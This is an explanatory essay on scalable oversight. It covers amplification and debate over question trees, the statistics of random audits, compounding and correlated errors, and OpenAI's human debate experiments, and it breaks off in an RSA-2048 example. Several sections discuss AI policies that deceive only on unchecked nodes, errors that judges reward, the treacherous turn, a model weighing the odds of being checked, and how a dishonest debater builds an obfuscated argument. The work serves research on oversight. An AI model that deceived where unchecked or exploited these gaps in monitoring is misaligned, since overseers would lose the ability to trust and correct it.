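# Systematic failures in rarely checked branches of question trees answered by trained AI models

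## Question trees and policies trained on a sample of their nodes

A question tree consists of a hard question, its sub-questions, their sub-questions, and so on down to questions that a person can judge directly. Researchers in scalable oversight, the part of AI safety that studies how to supervise AI systems on work too difficult for people to check unaided, have trained models using such trees since at least 2018. The trees are usually far too large for anyone to go through, so training covers only some of the questions in a tree. It remains an open problem whether a model that behaves well on the checked questions also behaves well on the others.

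*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives comparing two designs for a public transit system as an example of a task that needs this approach. A model that copies human judgement will copy its mistakes, and data on how transit systems turn out take ten years to arrive.

Suppose a city receives a three-hundred-page report concluding that the first of two designs is better, and the council wants to know whether that conclusion is sound. In the decomposition that Christiano and colleagues sketch, the question splits into whether the report is right about the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption from building work. Construction cost splits again into which earlier projects are comparable and how this one differs from them. A question near the bottom might be "Is the reported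 cost of the tram line cited on page 212 correct?", which a clerk with the published accounts can settle in ten minutes.

Every question in the tree is a node. A leaf is a node that someone judges directly, and a branch is a node with everything below it. A rule called the aggregator turns the answers to sub-questions into the answer to their parent. The aggregator for the construction estimate may require all of its parts to be true, while the one for the overall verdict weighs cost against usefulness, which takes a value judgement.

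If every node splits into q sub-questions for d levels, the tree has q^d leaves. With q = 5 and d = 6, that is 15,625 leaves, or about 2,600 hours of the clerk's time. With d = 10, it is 9.8 million leaves, or about 186 years of unbroken work. Real trees are less regular, but they grow in the same way. But a path from the top of the larger tree to a leaf has only ten steps. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that the length of a path grows with the logarithm of the size of the tree.

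### Amplification

Here, a policy is a model that can answer a question at any node. Amplification trains the policy to imitate the answers a person would give with the help of many copies of it. Later writers call the imitation step distillation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

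In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, training starts with a question drawn from a fixed distribution. A person asks a helpful sub-question, the current policy answers it, and after a set number of these exchanges the person answers the original question. (In the experiments, a hand-written program took the person's role.) A second model is trained on records of these exchanges to predict which sub-questions the person will ask and how the person will combine the replies. This model then replaces the person and generates many questions with answers, which are used to train the policy to answer directly, without asking sub-questions. All of these processes run in parallel.

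At first the policy answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help and learns only what the person can answer alone. The person can then use the policy's answers to these simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the policy learns in turn. If all goes well, the result approximates an exponentially large team of people working on one question. However, each training step covers at most one node and its immediate sub-questions, and the finished policy does not work through the tree and may reach its answer in a quite different way.

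Mistakes at nodes that training skips can still affect what the policy learns at other nodes. When the policy learns to answer a question about construction costs, its training target is built from its own answers to the sub-questions. If those answers are consistently wrong about tunnelling, and no one has caught the mistake at a sampled node (one on which someone trained or checked the policy), the target for the parent question will contain the error, and training will teach the policy to repeat it there.

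Christiano and colleagues say that, for training to succeed, the distribution must include the sub-questions that come up along the way as well as the questions anyone cares about. They could ensure this in their toy problems. One problem asked where an element ends up after k applications of a permutation, with k between 2 and 63, and the decomposition answered it by asking the same question for half of k. Repeated halving always leads to 2 or 3. Drawing k uniformly would have made those two values about 3 per cent of the training questions, but they instead drew the number of binary digits in k uniformly, which raised the share to 20 per cent.

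Nobody can do the same for the transit report, because nobody has a list of the sub-questions in its tree. Christiano and colleagues leave the construction of a suitable distribution to whoever designs a realistic system. They also observe that the distribution determines how a model divides its capacity among questions. A kind of question that is rare in training would then receive little capacity, and the policy would answer it poorly wherever it occurs in the tree. That would be a systematic failure, an error that recurs on a recognisable kind of node. Unlike random noise, it would not average out over many nodes.

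### Recursive debate and the PSPACE result

Debate uses the same tree differently. Beth Barnes, a researcher who organised debates between people while at OpenAI, said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that amplification learns to imitate small parts of the tree and then composes them, while in debate two models follow one path down the tree until they reach something a human can check.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a zero-sum game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question and a human judge decides who won. In the recursive form, Alice splits the question and makes claims, and Bob tests them. Suppose Alice claims that the transit report is sound, and that it is right about usefulness, cost and risks. Bob disputes one of the last three claims, say the one about cost. The other two drop out of the debate, and Alice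 has to defend the claim about cost by splitting it and answering each part. Bob then picks one of those answers to dispute. After d rounds, the debate has narrowed to the cost of the tram line on page 212, which the judge looks up. Alice wins the entire debate if her figure is true and loses it otherwise.

A single leaf can be this informative because, if the sub-answers really determine the answer to their parent, a false answer at the top requires at least one false answer on every level below it. Bob can therefore always follow false answers down to a false leaf when Alice's top answer is false, and he can't reach one if all her answers are true. A leaf that passes the check is evidence about the whole tree, including the millions of leaves that nobody opened, but only if Bob would have found a false leaf had there been one. Barnes attached the same condition to reading a debate transcript.

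Irving and colleagues formalized the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The class includes recursion over exponentially large trees, as long as their depth is polynomial. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer if both sides play optimally.

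The proof is short. Alice wins a debate about a question Q exactly when

∃s₁ ∀s₂ ∃s₃ … H(Q, s₁, s₂, s₃, …) = 1,

that is, when she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. A textbook result puts every PSPACE problem into this form. A polynomial-time judge without debaters can decide only the problems in P, and a judge who checks one proposed solution gets as far as NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them.

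As an example of the theorem, suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2^n. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count must be wrong for the lower half or the upper half, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob chooses again. After n rounds one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Before that test, the judge does nothing harder than addition and subtraction. For n = 200 this takes 200 rounds, while the best known algorithm for the count takes roughly 2^100 steps.

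When OpenAI announced *AI safety via debate* (2018), it said it believed that this or a similar approach could eventually help train systems for tasks far beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences. The paper bases the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and says that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical matter.

The authors present the complexity results only as analogies. The results assume a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power, and they depend heavily on the second assumption. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs the true count for every range that Bob might pick, and Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, criticise the original framework for assuming that the honest side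 can simulate an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the PSPACE result requires Bob to determine directly which of Alice's sub-answers is flawed, and that this may take far more computation than posing the sub-problems. When neither debater can find the flaw, the result is an obfuscated argument, a difficulty that later emerged in experiments with human debaters.

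### Which nodes training visits

The argument that debate might reach branches that amplification misses comes from a comment thread on the AI Alignment Forum, under a link to the debate paper (ESRogs, 2018, *AI Safety via Debate*). Wei Dai asked how adding reinforcement learning would bring amplification closer to debate. Paul Christiano, co-author of both 2018 papers, replied that he saw the main advantage of debate in the choice of which sub-questions to train on. An error deep in an amplification tree, he wrote, "may never be visited by the amplification training process", whereas a strategic debater could steer towards it. He added that this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

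If one leaf in the ten-level transit tree is wrong, a random descent reaches it once in 9.8 million attempts. If Bob can tell at each level which claim is false, he reaches it in ten moves. He wins when he gets there, so training makes him more likely to go there and pushes Alice to get that leaf right. In a reply that Wei Dai posted for him in the same thread, Geoffrey Irving made the related point that a human may find it hard to ask the sub-question that reveals a flaw.

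Amplification could share this advantage with debate. Irving and colleagues note that one could train the questioner in an amplification scheme adversarially, to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make the two methods similar. The advantage arises when an opponent who is rewarded for finding errors selects the nodes, rather than a fixed distribution.

Christiano's "potentially" matters because Bob can steer towards an error only if he has some idea of where it lies. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same network for both debaters so that neither is stronger, but then a gap in Alice's knowledge is likely to be a gap in Bob's too. Bob has also learned where to look from earlier debates, which were themselves a sample of paths. His skill can also decay. The 2018 paper describes how both debaters could become honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none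 to point out, after which one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. When the policy is in use, it normally answers without any debate, so Bob can protect against errors only through the effect he has already had on Alice during training.

### Three ways a branch can fail

A policy may answer wrongly in an unvisited branch through honest inability, meaning that it lacks the knowledge or skill to answer correctly. Barnes told Filan that debate does little here, since its purpose is to draw out knowledge a model already has. Depth makes inability worse because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers at the level below, and Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each level for this reason. Irving and colleagues regard ignorance as harmless when the model reports it. Confident wrong answers are the problem, and more training on the relevant kind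 of node should reduce them, provided that someone thinks to include such nodes.

A rewarded error, by contrast, arises when the judge misses a mistake, so the mistaken answer earns as much as a correct one, or more if it is also more persuasive. Suppose judges regularly accept the statement that a cost estimate "already allows for inflation" without checking it. Training will then spread that statement to every node where judges accept it, including sampled nodes. A random spot-check by the same judge misses the error again, so the count of errors found stays at zero. Christiano and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances. Catching a rewarded error requires a better judge, or a Bob who can make the flaw clear to the current one.

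If a policy deceives only on unchecked nodes, even a perfect judge will find no sign of it in the sample. Such a policy answers correctly on nodes that resemble the ones people check and falsely on others, which it can do only if something in the question, such as its subject or the stakes, separates the two groups. Every answer checked in training is right, so training does not correct the false ones. Irving and colleagues discuss the extreme case, called the treacherous turn, in which the first successful manipulation of a human already frees the model from control. They concede that watching for early attempts does not cover this case. They also describe an uneasy choice between making debate safer through agents that stay honest throughout training and making it safer through the ability to correct a sudden large defection. A system that relies only on the agents' honesty is probably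 not stable, because its ability to correct defections has never been tested.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish what a protocol guarantees for debaters with given computing power, and how many nodes a check must examine for its result to be informative. It applies most clearly to rewarded errors, because a proof can assume the worst possible Alice. It does not cover whether gradient descent produces the Bob that the proof requires.

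Experiments with human debaters test whether a clever and dishonest Alice can win in practice. In the experiments Barnes described, people who knew physics well debated before judges who knew little physics and were recruited from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. She pointed out that debate is easier to test with people than a question tree, because a debate needs only two debaters and a judge, while acting out a tree of thirty nodes takes thirty people who must not know the whole context.

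Trained models provide a third body of evidence, which has grown in 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training with feedback from an AI judge. In one of its protocols, the judge must decide whether Alice's original answer is correct, knowing that Bob stands to win if it is not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether, in domains with verifiable answers, debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than the answer alone or a single model's advice. Known answers let experimenters count the errors a judge missed, which is necessary for studying rewarded errors. They help less with deception that appears only where nobody checks, unless the experimenters plant it.

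Safety cases are meant to combine these pieces into a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is the main example for debate. Such an argument needs debate to supply a trustworthy reward. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it also needs assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Exploration is the most relevant to the unvisited branches, because training can't reward or correct a kind of answer that the model never tries during training.

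## What random checks can establish about a large tree

Suppose a question tree splits in two at every node for 20 levels, which gives it 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. An auditor draws leaves at random and judges every one of them correctly. If k of the N leaves are flawed, one draw misses the flaws with probability 1 − k/N, and m independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − k/N)^m. The chance of a catch is therefore

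1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

For 10,000 checks of this tree, the formula gives:

| Flawed leaves in the tree | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 per cent |
| 10 | 9.1 per cent |
| 100 | 61 per cent |
| 315 | 95 per cent |
| 1,000 | 99.99 per cent |

At ten minutes a leaf, these checks would take the clerk from the transit example about 1,670 hours, and they would miss a single flaw 99 times out of 100. Drawing each leaf at most once hardly changes this. The chance of finding a single flaw is then exactly m/N, so a 95 per cent chance requires opening 95 per cent of the leaves.

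The auditor does not know k and usually has to work out from a clean sample how high the flaw rate could be. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives the highest flaw rate p at which a clean sample of m leaves would still occur one time in twenty. For large m this is close to 3/m, an approximation called the rule of three. After 10,000 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the flaw rate is below about 0.03 per cent, which means that about 315 leaves could still be flawed. The bound on the rate does not depend on the size of the tree, so after the same clean sample from the transit tree, with its 9.8 million leaves, about 2,900 leaves could be flawed. Tightening the bound takes either more checks or further assumptions, such as those behind statistical forecasts of rare failures.

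The damage from 315 flawed leaves depends on the aggregator. If every node requires both of its parts to be true, one flawed leaf overturns the answer at the top, while a more robust aggregator may still give the right answer despite many scattered flaws. Random checking is close to useless for a tree of strict requirements unless it covers nearly every leaf. It does give a good estimate of how often the policy errs on leaves like those sampled, which is the right thing to know when each error does little harm and the harms simply add up.

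### When something other than chance picks the nodes

An average over sampled nodes is an average over whatever process drew them. Let p(x) be the probability that training or auditing visits node x, q(x) the probability that some other process visits it, and e(x) the probability that the policy errs there. The measured error is Σ p(x)e(x). If the other process visits no node more than w times as often as training did, so that q(x) ≤ w·p(x) everywhere, then

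Σ q(x)e(x) ≤ w · Σ p(x)e(x).

So the error under the new process is at most w times the measured error. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because the new process may make its extra visits to exactly the nodes where the policy errs.

In the binary tree, w grows quickly with slight steering. A process that picks a particular branch with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 at each of 20 splits reaches the leaf at the end 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times as often as a random descent. A measured rate of 0.03 per cent then guarantees only that the process's error rate is at most about 1.1 per cent. With a probability of 0.7, w is 837 and the guaranteed limit is 25 per cent. For a process that chooses its path deliberately, w is 2²⁰, about a million, and the bound is 314, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee an error below 1 per cent at a leaf chosen in this way, the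 auditor would need a measured rate below one in 100 million. A single flawed leaf makes the rate about one in a million, so the auditor would have to show that the tree has no flawed leaves. For a node that training never visits, p(x) is zero and no finite w exists.

Bob is such a process, but Alice steers too, since she decides how to split the question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this to the people who judge the leaves. Suppose these judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the questions that people normally receive. Trained debaters may produce very different questions, most of which the judges get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make the debate safe.

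According to the post, anyone can also find out what questions the debaters produce by running them. An auditor should therefore sample from those questions, which brings w back to 1 for the current debaters. More training will change the debaters and their questions, so the auditor has to keep sampling. A commenter on the post also raised the problem of knowing which human answers are wrong. One reply was to spend far more on a subset, with larger teams of experts and more time. Another was to raise ε until the protocol can no longer solve useful problems and then lower it a little, which its proponent conceded "isn't amazing". That procedure sets ε by how much error the protocol can tolerate and doesn't establish how often people actually err.

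### Compounding error in imitation learning

Robotics researchers found a version of this problem that involves no adversary. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies learners that copy an expert's demonstrations, for instance in a racing game. The learner's own actions determine what it sees next. If a bad turn takes the car to the edge of the track, where the expert never drove, the learner has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another bad turn.

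If the learner errs at an average rate of ε over T steps in the situations that the expert encounters, the chance that it ever leaves the expert's course is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may err at every remaining step, up to T of them, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 expected if each step were a fresh draw from the expert's situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

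In a question tree, a bad split corresponds to the bad turn. If the policy splits a question about the cost of a tram line in a confused way, the sub-questions will be unlike those from a sensible split, and the policy's accuracy on sensible sub-questions will be a poor guide to how it handles them. Over a path of 20 levels, the multiplier on ε can then be as high as 400 instead of 20. That is bad but still far below a million, because the policy has to make a rare mistake before it reaches such sub-questions, whereas an opponent who picks branches can go straight to the bad leaf.

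Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), trains the learner on the situations its own actions lead to. The expert first demonstrates the task and the learner copies. Then the learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This cycle repeats for a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. If ε is the error rate on the learner's own situations, the extra cost falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. u is a small constant when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when a mistake can't be repaired, which brings back the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Super Mario Bros.

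Amplification is likewise meant to train on the sub-questions that arise along the way, but it lacks an expert like DAgger's, who can say what to do in any situation. The person in that role relies on copies of the policy, which may share its errors. DAgger also covers only the nodes that the policy reaches by itself, which may not include the ones an opponent would pick.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth in T if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and training minimises the log loss, which penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Language models normally meet the last two conditions. But people are not deterministic, and the paper also shows that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts who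 act partly at random. It also assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which is doubtful when the expert is a person assisted by many copies of the learner.

Their result concerns how well a learner can do with a given number of demonstrations. It does not help an auditor who has only measured an error rate of ε on situations the expert encounters, because the T²ε bound is still tight for that measurement.

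Compounding can also be much worse than quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a learner controls a continuous quantity such as a force, errors can grow exponentially in the number of steps, even in a physically stable system. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), no change to the learning procedure alone avoids this, though compounding appears milder when the actions are discrete. Questions and answers in text are discrete, so I would not carry the exponential result over to question trees. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the compounding, even in unstable systems. This finding is more relevant here because question trees lack good coverage.

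### Random and systematic error

The usual cure for random error is to ask several times. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 10 per cent, independently of the others, and a majority of five decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three answers are, which has a probability of

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or just under 1 per cent. Now suppose that one question in ten concerns tunnelling, and that the policy always gets those wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is again 10 per cent, but all five answers about tunnelling are wrong and the majority vote changes nothing. If the policy is wrong about tunnelling only 60 per cent of the time, voting makes matters worse, raising the error on those questions to 68 per cent.

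Christiano treats these as separate problems. Reliability amplification is the problem of making a policy fail less often when its failures occur at random, whatever the input. Ordinary amplification makes such failures more frequent. A person who relies on ten copies, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time, gets at least one bad contribution almost 10 per cent of the time, and each further level multiplies the rate again. Christiano proposes having three copies discuss a question, each suggest an answer, and then vote. If the two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, a failure rate of ε drops to about 3ε².

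Whether this is enough depends on the starting rate. If the rate starts at 1 per cent, the vote lowers it to 0.03 per cent and relying on ten such trios raises it to 0.3 per cent, so repeating the two steps keeps lowering it. If it starts at 5 per cent, the same two steps raise it to 7 per cent, and repeating them raises it further. The break-even point is a little above 3 per cent.

The scheme also needs sound copies to recognise each other's answers as good. In Christiano's counterexample, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't tell that two different good answers are both good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. The scheme also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others.

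*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting at the scale of the binary tree. The task was to move a stack of 20 disks between three pegs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves. Each call to the language model GPT-4.1 mini received the general strategy and the current position, and proposed one move. The system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. All 1,048,575 accepted moves were correct.

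If the right move has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of j votes selects the right move with probability p^j / (p^j + (1 − p)^j). With p = 0.999 and j = 3, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. At a step where p is 0.4, a wrong move wins 77 per cent of the time, and requiring a longer lead raises that figure. So the method works if no step has a wrong answer that is more likely than the right one. A single such step would probably have ruined the run.

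Random checks beforehand could not have ruled out particular steps on which the model tended to fail. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, found none on which it failed both times, and concluded that its errors were sufficiently independent. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were also both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce, at least when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors. The run succeeded, but a random sample of 10,000 steps had only a 1 per cent chance of including any particular troublesome step.

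Polling different models does not reliably avoid shared errors, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against one third expected by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures, so the problem may well grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4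 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

The arithmetic of correlated votes explains why adding voters does so little. For n voters, each right with probability p and with an average correlation of r between them, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

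As the number of voters n grows, the variance of their average vote approaches p(1 − p)r instead of zero. With r = 0.2, that limit equals the variance for five independent voters.

Correlation between sub-answers can mislead an aggregator even when none of them is strictly wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for safety assessments that AI agents compile from many pieces of research. If five supporting results each have a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken, all five will be mistaken in one case in 100,000 if they are independent, but in one case in ten if they all rest on the same assumption. A spot-check of each result could find every stated uncertainty correct and still miss that the combined verdict is far too confident.

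Christiano's problem of security amplification concerns errors that depend on the input. He measures a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. This is a better measure than how common such inputs are, because a bad input may be one in a billion at random and still be easy to find for someone who looks for it. He imagines a policy that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. His idea is to break the input into pieces so small that no copy of the policy ever reads the whole phrase, with each copy working from abstract descriptions of what the others have read. An attacker would then have to get the system to produce the phrase by itself. But some intuitive judgements can't be broken down further, and a flaw in one of those could survive. Christiano later concluded that this method would not work on its own.

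*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for arguments that hold up despite the human judges' blind spots. Before debating Alice, Bob picks a class of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of some agreed distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that class, Bob may dictate the answer. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive human errors on any such class. No debater could list the whole class, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, at the start and asking it about each question as it arises.

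This protection has a serious drawback. A commenter objected that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the dispute. In the binary tree, an ε of 0.03 per cent lets Bob overwrite about 315 leaves, and he needs to overwrite only one if every part of the argument must be true. Alice would lose even when she is right, unless her argument has a lot of redundancy.

### When a penalty deters

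Ticket inspectors on a tram check few passengers, but a large enough fine makes most people buy a ticket. Random checks of a question tree could work in the same way. Suppose that, compared with an honest answer, a false one brings the policy a gain of g if no check exposes it and a loss of L if one does. With a check probability of c and a checker who always recognises a false answer, the average return on a false answer is (1 − c)g − cL. Honesty pays if

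cL > (1 − c)g.

At a check rate of 1 per cent, a false answer is a bad bet only if the loss when it is caught exceeds 99 times the gain when it is missed. For 10,000 checks in the binary tree, the loss has to exceed about 104 times the gain. This result is much more encouraging than the one for detection, because checks that miss a lone false answer 99 times out of 100 could still make it a bad bet.

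If the checker recognises a false answer only with probability d, c becomes cd in the formula. With c at 1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, the loss must exceed 999 times the gain, and with d at zero, no loss is large enough. A very large L also causes problems if the checker sometimes condemns honest answers. If the checker does so in a fraction f of checks on honest answers, the condition becomes c(d − f)L > (1 − cd)g. When the checker condemns true and false answers equally often, no loss is large enough to deter false answers.

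The errors that matter most probably have a low d. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model grades another, it marks wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models weaker than itself. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human reviewers' approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If two kinds of false answer are equally common, but checkers recognise one 90 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time, penalties will quickly remove the first kind. Nearly all the false answers left will then be of the second kind, so a clean sample will be weaker evidence than it was before training, and every estimate of d based on the earlier mix will be too high.

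The formula also assumes that the policy responds to the average return, whereas training responds to the gains and losses that actually occur. Suppose an unchecked false answer gains reward on a kind of question that makes up one in a million training questions. This kind comes up about ten times in ten million questions. At a check rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of penalties is 0.1, so about nine training runs in ten include no penalty, while the false answer is rewarded about ten times. In those runs, training reinforces the false answer however large L is. Drawing or checking that kind of question more often would fix this, but someone would first have to know that the kind exists.

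If the policy gives false answers only outside training, training never penalises them. Announcing a penalty might be enough to deter a model that can reason about its situation. But its honesty would then depend on its estimate of c, and the penalty would give it no reason to be honest at nodes where it could tell that nobody would check.

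## Experiments with human debaters: errors that nobody could locate

Random checks reach too few nodes of a large tree to rule out a rare flaw, so debate depends on Bob's ability to steer towards the flaw. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tested this ability with people in the debaters' roles. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false.

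### The physics debates

In the first stage of the work, described in *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules that would let a layperson get the truth out of two experts, one of whom was lying. They did this because paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson produces lazy and incorrect answers, and rewarding a model with superhuman knowledge of physics in the same way would have the same effect.

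Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

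The first judges, recruited online, often read carelessly, so the team introduced a screening test. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected attentive people who would still find the debate questions hard. But early debates failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

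In those free-text debates, the dishonest side dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of its argument. The team responded with a structured format. In each round, both sides give an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. Each person is Alice for their own argument and Bob for their opponent's. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the last round decides the debate. In a later version, debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. Barnes explained to Filan that a Bob who knows where the mistake is will win these points back when he reaches it, while a Bob who is bluffing keeps losing points.

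The dishonest side could still exploit ambiguous words. In one debate, it argued that an iceberg sinks lower when trapped air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills over. The dishonest side could say "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the honest side attacked the claim about displacement, or that it included the air if the honest side attacked the conclusion about spilling. Cross-examination addresses this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement. Bob can then ask what the words meant of a copy that does not know which part of the argument is now under attack. Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

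These rules help Bob show the judge a mistake he has found in an argument, but they are of little use if he doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes ran into such a case while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. The honest side was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step.

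Barnes and colleagues wanted the outcome to depend on one very small claim, which they thought would work better in fields the judge does not understand. A judge who compared the two arguments as wholes might have found the one for perpetual motion more convincing.

### What the judge sees

In an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false and both debaters know it. A few steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which, and the argument is too large for a simple search to find them. The debater disputing the conclusion can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

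Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 leaves, all of which must be true for it to hold, and exactly one is false. Bob honestly says that there is a flaw but that he can't locate it. If all 1,024 leaves were true, Bob could lie and say the same thing. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, Alice saying that a flaw is unlikely enough to trust it, and Bob saying the opposite.

Checking the leaf at the end of the debate hardly helps. If Alice is right, every leaf is true, but if she is wrong, Bob has to choose his path at random and still reaches a true leaf 1,023 times out of 1,024. A judge who watched 100 debates about the false argument would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing only true leaves.

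The judge also needs a rule for debates in which Bob fails to show a flaw. The team at first treated the argument as correct in such cases, which lets obfuscated arguments win. The opposite rule would let Bob defeat any long, correct argument by claiming that it contained a flaw somewhere. An honest Alice could avoid this defeat if she convinced the judge that Bob would have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano are concerned with cases where Bob would not have found it, where Alice does not know whether he would have, or where she knows he would have only from experience that she can't convey in a debate.

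Length does not distinguish false arguments from correct ones, because arguments for correct answers can also be long. In two partly expanded trees for correct answers, Barnes and Christiano counted around 30 nodes in one and more than 20 in the other. The largest disagreement at a leaf in the first tree was between a probability of about 100 per cent and one of 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a physical claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much. An argument that differs from the way its author reached the conclusion is not suspicious either, because honest experts also have to replace their intuitive shortcuts with steps that a layperson can follow.

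To build an obfuscated argument, a debater starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support the answer if the judge assumes it is true. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

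### Factoring a large number

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes which are very hard to find. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors apart from itself. She picks a number X such that a factor seems as likely to lie on one side of it as on the other, and argues:

1. There is no prime factor smaller than X.
2. There is no prime factor larger than X.

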